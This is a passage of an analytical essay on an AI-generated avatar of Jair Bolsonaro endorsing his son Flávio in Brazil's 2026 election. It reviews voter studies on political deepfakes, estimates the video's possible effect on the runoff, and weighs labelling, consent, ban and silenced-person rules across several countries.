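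Participants disapproved, but they did not like the party significantly less than the control group did, whether they were its supporters, its opponents or independents. Further tests ruled out any substantial drop. However, Jungherr and colleagues used short written descriptions, and a deceptive video might provoke a stronger reaction. American voters are also unusually polarised, although Brazil's runoff appeared polarised too.

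These studies suggest that campaigns may have an incentive not to label AI material. A campaign may lose some trust if it uses a label, while undisclosed fakes may not hurt its popularity even after voters learn about them. Brazilian campaigns were legally required to label their material, but if the American results apply to them, they could not count on voters to reward them for doing so.

Avatars that talk to voters may meet more resistance than prepared videos. For *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026), Jungherr and Rauchfleisch surveyed 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in the United Kingdom. The researchers varied whether a campaign wanted to inform or persuade, and whether a person or an AI system would speak to voters. Respondents in both countries judged the AI version more negatively on five measures.

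### What did Brazilian voters think?

An August poll by Quaest found that 73% of Brazilians rejected the use of AI in campaigns (Jornal do Commercio's *Quaest*, 2026) and 21% favoured it (O Dia's *Maioria dos eleitores rejeita uso de IA em campanhas, aponta Quaest*, 2026). Jornal do Commercio linked the growing interest in the subject to the Bolsonaro avatar. The results are hard to apply to the avatar, because people asked about AI in campaigns in general could have been thinking of anything from a labelled tribute to a fake scandal.

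Fonseca (2026) reported in *92% dos eleitores rejeitam uso de deepfake contra adversários políticos* that 92% of voters in another August poll rejected using deepfakes against opponents. The avatar did not attack a rival candidate, so that question does not cover it. People aged 25 to 44 and those with a university education were the most confident that they could spot manipulated content, but Clark and Lewandowsky note that people tend to overestimate how well they can tell real videos from fake ones.

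In September, more than 58% of Brazilians expected AI to influence votes, according to *Mais de 58% dos brasileiros acreditam que IA vai influenciar voto* (Schelp, 2026). This measures how worried people were, or perhaps how much news they had read, rather than how many votes AI changed.

Polls about voters' motives offer some indirect evidence on Jair Bolsonaro's endorsement. In mid-October, the polling institute Datafolha found that 17% of Flávio's voters were voting for him to defeat Lula, down from 25% a week earlier, according to Jornal de Brasília's *17% dos eleitores de Flávio Bolsonaro dizem votar nele para derrotar Lula* (2026). Passos (2026), in *Datafolha*, reported that a wish for change and rejection of the PT drove support for Flávio, while social programmes helped Lula.

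None of these motives is about Flávio's father, but the endorsement may help explain why voters who wanted the PT out chose Flávio over his rivals on the right. People are also not very good at explaining their own votes, so someone who gives "change" as a reason may have considered Flávio only because of his surname.

Even if Jair's endorsement strongly influenced voters, it would be unclear how much the avatar contributed, because the letter had already made his support public. At most, the video could remind voters of that support or move them emotionally.

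### Could the controversy have mattered more than the video?

The dispute gave the endorsement far more attention than a 46-second clip would normally get. Every report about the court cases repeated that Jair Bolsonaro backed his son, but voters also learned from them that his son's campaign might have broken the rules, so the publicity could have helped or hurt Flávio.

In an experiment in India, Neyazi, Tan and Kuru had supporters of different parties read about the other side's use of deepfakes (*Campaign Deepfakes and Affective Polarization*, 2025). Reading the article did not make them more polarised in their feelings about coalitions, parties or leaders. The American experiment by Jungherr and colleagues, whose participants also only read about what a party had done, supports a similar conclusion.

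But neither experiment reproduced weeks of coverage or a story that let the candidate's allies say a judge was silencing a sick man. If the controversy helped Flávio, it probably did so by making his supporters angrier at Moraes, an effect that a general study of deepfake news would not detect.

News about deceptive AI may have a clearer effect on opinions about AI itself. In another experiment by Jungherr and colleagues, with 1,985 Americans, 38% of those who had read about deceptive uses of AI in campaigns supported a complete stop to AI development and use, compared with 29% of the control group.

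### What experiment is missing?

No published experiment seems to have tested an openly synthetic likeness of a real leader who could not appear in person. Research has focused on damaging fakes. But in a database described in Tech Policy Press' *Scrutinizing the Many Faces of Political Deepfakes*, most political deepfakes were not meant to mislead, and many promoted a candidate.

A good test would assign voters at random to five groups. One would receive no message. The others would receive the same endorsement as:

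- written text
- genuine old footage
- an avatar with a label
- an avatar without a label

Researchers would need a real clip of Bolsonaro praising Flávio and would copy his sentences into the other versions, because they can script an avatar but not an existing recording.

Comparing the text with no message would measure the effect of the endorsement itself, and comparing the text with the old footage would show what Bolsonaro's face and voice add. Comparing the footage with the unlabelled avatar would show whether the synthetic copy works as well. The difference between the labelled and unlabelled avatars would be the effect of the label. The researchers should also ask participants who they think chose the words.

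They would need to contact people again after a week and after about three months, because the damage in the study by Hameleers and colleagues faded quickly. To have an 80% chance of detecting a three-point difference in vote choice between two groups, they would need about 4,400 people per group, or 22,000 across all five groups. Detecting a one-point difference would take about 39,000 per group. Asking participants beforehand how they planned to vote would reduce these numbers considerably, because most people don't change their minds.

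The unlabelled version would deceive voters about a real politician, so researchers should run the experiment after an election and tell all participants the truth at the end. They could also measure the effect of the publicity by having a separate group read news reports about the dispute.

### Could one short video have changed the result?

Lula won the runoff by 4,430,191 votes. Each voter who switched from Lula to Flávio would have cut that margin by two, so Flávio needed 2,215,096 people to switch to win. Each nonvoter who turned out for him would have cut it by only one, so he would have needed twice as many.

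The number of votes the video switched is roughly the number of voters who saw it, times the share of them who would otherwise have chosen Lula, times the share of those Lula voters who changed sides. None of these numbers is known for the avatar, so any estimate depends on assumptions.

The video's total audience has not been published. The Suharto deepfake had 4.7 million views on X, and Imran Khan's online rally drew about 4.5 million, so 5 million is a plausible low figure. The calculation counts every view as a different Brazilian voter, which overstates the number of voters reached. It also assumes that a quarter of viewers leaned towards Lula, because a PL convention mainly attracts the party's own supporters. The two higher estimates assume a larger and more balanced audience, which is possible if the clip spread widely on social media.

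The last number is based on the shift of almost 10 points in the experiment with policy messages, counted as if one Lula voter in ten had switched. The calculation also assumes that the effect lasted the 13 weeks from the convention to the runoff.

| Estimate | Voters who saw the video | Share leaning to Lula | Share of those who switched | Votes switched | Share of the number needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
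| Low | 5 million | 25% | 10% | 125,000 | 6% |
| High | 20 million | 40% | 10% | 800,000 | 36% |
| Extreme | 40 million | 50% | 10% | 2,000,000 | 90% |

Flávio would have lost even under the extreme estimate, which assumes that the video's audience was equal in size to almost a third of those who cast a valid vote. In the low estimate, only 1.25 million viewers leaned towards Lula, so Flávio would have lost even if all of them had switched to him.

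One in ten is also far too high a switching rate. A 10-point move on an opinion scale can mean that many people became slightly more favourable but none changed sides. People's views on how colleges should pay athletes are much easier to change than their choice between Lula and a Bolsonaro. If one in a hundred switched, the three estimates would fall to 12,500, 80,000 and 200,000 votes.

Showing the avatar again just before the runoff would have kept its effect from fading before the vote, but few voters were still open to persuasion by then. In mid-October, Datafolha found that 93% did not intend to change candidate (Barbosa, 2026, *Quem está mais firme no voto entre Flávio e Lula*). If the same percentage held among Lula's eventual voters, about 4.5 million of them might still have switched, and the video would have had to win over almost half of that group.

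By the same arithmetic, the avatar is unlikely to have caused Flávio's defeat. A backlash would have had to drive more than two million of his voters to Lula. Jungherr and colleagues found no significant loss of favourability even for parties that had used AI to deceive people.

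## Should an openly labelled avatar of a politician be allowed?

An openly labelled avatar should probably be allowed if the politician it shows has agreed to the message and the label makes that clear. Imran Khan's AI speech from prison would roughly meet that standard, because his party built it from his notes and said so in a caption. The Bolsonaro video would not, if his lawyers were right that he never authorised it. Few existing laws use this standard, and there are serious arguments for both stricter and more lenient rules.

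Lawmakers have four main options. They can allow any labelled avatar, require the consent of the person it shows, or ban realistic likenesses from campaigns. They can also forbid anyone to use the likeness of a person whom a court has silenced, whether or not it was made with AI.

### Allow any avatar that carries a label

The main appeal of relying on labels is that voters who know a computer made a video can decide for themselves what it is worth, and no judge has to choose which endorsements they may hear. A labelling rule is also easy to follow and applies equally to government and opposition, which matters in Brazil, where each side distrusts some of the judges.

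The European Union takes roughly this approach. From 2 August 2026, Article 50 of its AI Act requires anyone who uses AI professionally to make a deepfake to disclose that the content is artificial by the time people first see it. The article doesn't require the consent of the person shown or ban deepfakes from campaigns. The avatar's opening words would probably have met the disclosure requirement.

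India has stricter labelling rules. In October 2025 its Election Commission told parties to put a label covering at least a tenth of the picture on AI-generated campaign videos, and to name whoever was responsible for them. Separate rules from February 2026 require prominent labels on all synthetic content online, political or not. A spoken notice like the PL's would not have been enough in India, and the campaign has never said who made the video. Besides requiring labels, the commission barred parties from misrepresenting a person's identity or voice without consent in a way likely to mislead voters.

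The United States has no federal rule on AI in political advertising, but about 30 states regulate it. Disclaimer laws, like those in New Mexico and Mississippi, are the most common type, according to the law firm Wiley's *AI Restrictions in Political Ads*.

American judges have struck down some of these laws even though the laws exempted labelled material. Hawaii's Act 191 banned deceptive election media that could harm a candidate or change how people vote, unless the media carried a disclaimer. On a video, the disclaimer had to stay on screen throughout, in letters as large as any other text. In January 2026, Judge Shanlyn Park of the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii struck the law down in *Order (1) Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment*. She accepted that Hawaii had a compelling interest in protecting its elections, but found that the state had not shown why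 fact-checking, voter education and its existing fraud and defamation laws would be inadequate. The legal scholar Calvert welcomed the decision as a victory for satire in *Regulating Political Deepfakes* (2026).

Judge John Mendez struck down a Californian law, AB 2839, in August 2025. It punished deceptive fakes that were likely to harm a candidate but not flattering ones, which he considered viewpoint discrimination. The law let candidates post fakes of themselves if they labelled them, and it required satirists to label theirs too. Mendez wrote in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment (AB 2839)* (2025) that a compulsory disclaimer on satire "would kill the joke". His injunction protects only the two people and the company that sued.

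Neither law would have been much use against the avatar. California's did not cover content that helped a candidate. Hawaii's did, but only if a reasonable viewer would believe that the person shown had said the words, and the avatar began by saying that he had not. The rulings are also a weak guide to how an American court would treat a label on a party's own avatar, because the people who sued were humorists and the PL's video was not a joke.

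Park wrote in a footnote that Hawaii's law would probably be enforced only against hostile fakes, because "nobody will sue" over one that works in their favour. But Lula's allies sued over a video that only praised Flávio, which suggests that rivals may sue over favourable videos too, since anything that helps one candidate can hurt the others.

The main problem with relying on labels is that they address deception, which was never the strongest complaint about the avatar. *Brazil's Top Electoral Court Weighs a Bolsonaro Deepfake* (Santos, 2026) described the case as a test of whether such a video is illegal even without deceit. No label addresses the harm if it was that a man under a court order campaigned anyway, and an ordinary "made with AI" notice doesn't help if the harm was that somebody put words in his mouth.

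American voters seem uneasy even when a campaign imitates its own candidate. *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (Greenwood, 2026) describes a survey by the foundation of the American Association of Political Consultants, in which 84% of likely voters thought it unacceptable for a campaign to generate a voice that sounds like its own candidate. The figure was 95% for a video that shows an opponent saying things they never said. Julie Sweet of the association took the results to mean that voters don't want campaigns to trick them. She may be right, but the question as Greenwood reports it did not mention a label, so some of the 84% might accept a labelled clone.

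### Require the consent of the person shown

People who hear a politician say "I" expect the politician to stand behind the words. The politician's consent makes that true even if an aide wrote them, as is the case with most political speeches. It also lets voters hold the politician to what the avatar promised. Requiring consent also protects politicians from their own parties, which would need their leaders less if they could generate endorsements from them without asking.

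A consent rule would prohibit some material that a labelling rule allows. In March 2026, Reuters' *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* (2026) described an advertisement by the Republicans' Senate campaign committee, marked "AI-generated" in small type. It showed a synthetic James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, reciting social media posts that the real Talarico had written years earlier and appearing to comment on them approvingly. The posts were genuine, but Talarico had never filmed the video. A consent rule would not have stopped the committee from using the posts against him, because it could have printed them without his permission.

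Minnesota has something close to a consent rule. Its law makes it a crime, during set periods before a vote, to spread a deepfake made without the depicted person's consent and intended to influence an election. But the deepfake must also be realistic enough for a reasonable person to believe it. If Bolsonaro's lawyers were right, the video was made without his consent, but its opening disclosure would have given the campaign a good defence. To cover disclosed avatars, a consent rule would have to apply even when nobody is likely to be fooled.

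A rule requiring the politician's consent would also need an exception for satire, since politicians rarely agree to be mocked. That exception would cause disputes, but fewer over avatars like this one, because a sincere endorsement is hard to pass off as parody.

Bolsonaro's case is harder because he could not have consented without risking a return to prison. A consent rule would therefore have barred the PL from using his likeness, and his supporters could reasonably call that a trap.

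Still, the rule would have removed the campaign's incentive to use his voice without asking him, because doing so would have made the campaign responsible for breaking election law. If the campaign had asked and he had agreed, he would have been responsible for breaching his sentence.

A rule requiring consent would not itself have silenced Bolsonaro, because the court order was the obstacle to his consent. A judge could lift that obstacle by authorising a particular message, whereas the wording of Brazil's current ban on deepfakes can make even an authorised likeness illegal.

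### Ban realistic likenesses from campaigns

Since January 2024, South Korea has banned realistic deepfakes from election campaigning in the 90 days before a vote. Neither a label nor consent makes them legal in that period. Before then, campaigns may use them with a label. Offenders face up to seven years in prison or a fine of up to 50 million won for breaking the 90-day ban.

The PL showed the avatar 71 days before the first round, so the Korean rule would have prohibited it if officials counted a convention streamed on YouTube as campaigning. If the party had shown the same video before 6 July, the rule would have allowed it because it was labelled.

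Under a ban like this, investigators don't have to find out who approved a script or whether a notice was large enough. The ban also covers copies that have lost their labels. Daniel Schiff, a professor at Purdue University who has studied thousands of deepfakes, told Reuters that research suggests disclaimers don't stop false ads from persuading people. Campaigns would not lose much, since they could still use text, genuine recordings and live speakers.

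In the United States, Texas and Minnesota ban political deepfakes for a period before elections, and Maryland bans them all year, according to Axios' *AI deepfakes test Oregon election law* (2026). But these laws may not cover an openly labelled avatar, as Minnesota's definition shows, so such bans can be much narrower than South Korea's.

A complete ban would also prevent honest uses of AI. In 2024 Jennifer Wexton, an American congresswoman whose illness had badly affected her speech, addressed the House of Representatives through a clone of her own voice. It is hard to see who would benefit from barring a candidate in her position from campaigning that way. Lawmakers could make an exception for candidates who use their own likeness, but the law would then be close to a rule requiring consent.

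A ban would also partly silence leaders who are in prison unjustly. If Pakistan had had one, it would have applied to Khan's speech, even though he supplied the material himself. His party could still have conveyed his message by reading his notes aloud, but voters would not have heard it in his voice. That is a real loss for a man whom the censors had kept off radio and television. An authoritarian government can silence an opponent without an AI law, but a neutral-looking one would give it a respectable reason to do so.

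### Forbid the use of a silenced person's likeness

A labelled video of Bolsonaro endorsing his son would have caused much less trouble if he had been free to campaign. If an impersonator had delivered the same speech in São Paulo, the PT could have made the same complaint to Moraes. These comparisons suggest that the main issue was the court order, and that rules about AI are the wrong way to address it. A rule that protected such orders directly would also not need rewriting whenever the technology changed.

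No country is known to have a general law of this kind. The closest example is Moraes's ban on manifestos "including by third parties", which applied to only one prisoner. A general version would have prohibited the video regardless of its label and whether or not Bolsonaro had agreed to it.

In 1988 the British government imposed a similar ban, which kept the voices of representatives of Sinn Féin, the Irish republican party, and several other organisations off radio and television. Broadcasters hired actors to read the same words over the footage, and the government allowed it. The ban lasted until 1994 and did little to keep the message from the public. Moraes avoided that mistake by banning the message as well as the channels, which made his order much broader.

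The main weakness of this approach is that it relies on courts to convict fairly. Lula's conviction kept him out of the 2018 election, but the Supreme Court annulled it in 2021. Bolsonaro's supporters believe that his conviction is unjust too, and no law could apply only to prisoners who were rightly convicted. The approach would also restrict people whom no court has convicted of anything.

Lawmakers could at least limit the damage by applying the rule only where a court has expressly restricted the person's political speech, with an end date and a right of appeal, and only to messages in which an avatar speaks as that person. Even so, the rule would be dangerous in a country where the government controls the judges.

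### Is an avatar different from an actor, a letter or old footage?

Flávio's lawyers argued that the avatar was only a modern version of older campaign devices. The comparison is partly right, since all of them can show whom an absent leader supports, but they differ in how easily the audience can tell which part came from the leader.

Flávio was plainly using his own voice when he read out a letter written by his father, Jair Bolsonaro. Old footage shows Bolsonaro speaking his own words, but on an earlier occasion. An actor may speak invented lines, but the audience usually knows it is watching an actor. The avatar used a copy of Bolsonaro's voice to deliver new words, and it is not known who wrote them.

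This is a difference in kind only if the authorship is hidden. If the PL had made an avatar that read the letter of 11 July word for word, with a caption giving the source, it would have been more vivid than Flávio's reading but otherwise hardly different. Moraes would presumably have objected to it for the same reason.

The table shows how the four approaches would treat the July video and two variations on it.

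| Approach | The video, if Bolsonaro did not agree | The video, if he had agreed | His letter, read aloud by Flávio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow with a label | Legal | Legal | Legal |
| Require consent | Illegal | Legal under election law, but likely to breach his sentence | Legal under election law |
| Ban realistic likenesses | Illegal | Illegal | Legal |
| Forbid the use of a silenced person's likeness | Illegal | Illegal | Legal, unless the rule also covers his words |

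The last column suggests that AI did not make the decisive difference. Moraes had already punished the letter, which involved no AI, and three of the four approaches would not have covered it.

### Can anyone enforce these rules?

Marco Aurélio Mello, a former Supreme Court justice who also led the electoral court, told Brito and Magalhaes that AI is "virtually impossible to control". The evidence from the American midterm elections of November 2026 gives some support to his claim.

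*Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that the Wesleyan Media Project, a research group that tracks political advertising, found 220 campaign videos made at least partly with AI up to 11 October. Advertisers had spent more than $137 million on them, compared with less than $50,000 in 2024, and over 70% carried no disclosure. In an earlier count of 164 ads, published in the project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026), 69% had no disclaimer, and those ads accounted for 78% of the spending.

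These figures don't measure how many campaigns broke the law. Many of the videos needed no label, because some states don't require one and the count includes minor uses of AI, such as replacing stock footage of a handshake. *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads* (Franz and Ridout, 2026) attributes the missing labels to the patchwork of state laws. But the researchers found some of the ads by searching for disclaimers, which made labelled ads easier to find, so the true share without a label may well be higher.

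A legal duty to disclose AI use isn't always enough. New York requires disclosure, but an advertisement for Bruce Blakeman, the Republican candidate for governor, showed AI-generated versions of Governor Kathy Hochul and New York City Mayor Zohran Mamdani without mentioning AI. The state's Democratic Party filed a complaint in August, according to *AI ads are popular in the 2026 midterms* (Goldin, 2026). Oregon passed its disclosure law in 2024, but nobody tested it until 2026, OPB (2026) reported.

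Even campaigns that use a label can make it nearly useless. An advertisement for Ken Paxton, Talarico's Republican opponent, showed a rival from the Republican primary dancing with a Democrat and disclosed the use of AI in small type at the end. The PL's disclosure was much clearer.

Regulators could ask platforms to do more, but that is difficult too. Google and Meta make some political advertisers declare their use of AI. But *When it Comes to Understanding AI’s Impact on Elections*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, points out that the spreadsheet of political ads researchers can download from Facebook has no column for these declarations, so outsiders can't easily check who complied. California passed a law requiring platforms to remove deepfakes of candidates that users had reported, but Mendez struck it down as well, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged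 California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025).

Mello's pessimism fits anonymous accounts and private messages much better than it fits the avatar. The PL showed the video openly, so nobody had to trace the source or prove that AI was involved. The electoral court still took more than five weeks to decide the case.

Official avatars of well-known leaders are probably the easiest kind of political deepfake to police, because an endorsement has little effect unless voters believe it comes from the campaign. A court could require parties to file the script and the leader's signed consent before showing an avatar. This requirement would cost almost nothing, and it would have forced the PL to settle in advance whether Bolsonaro had agreed. It would not stop clones that supporters make at home and share privately.
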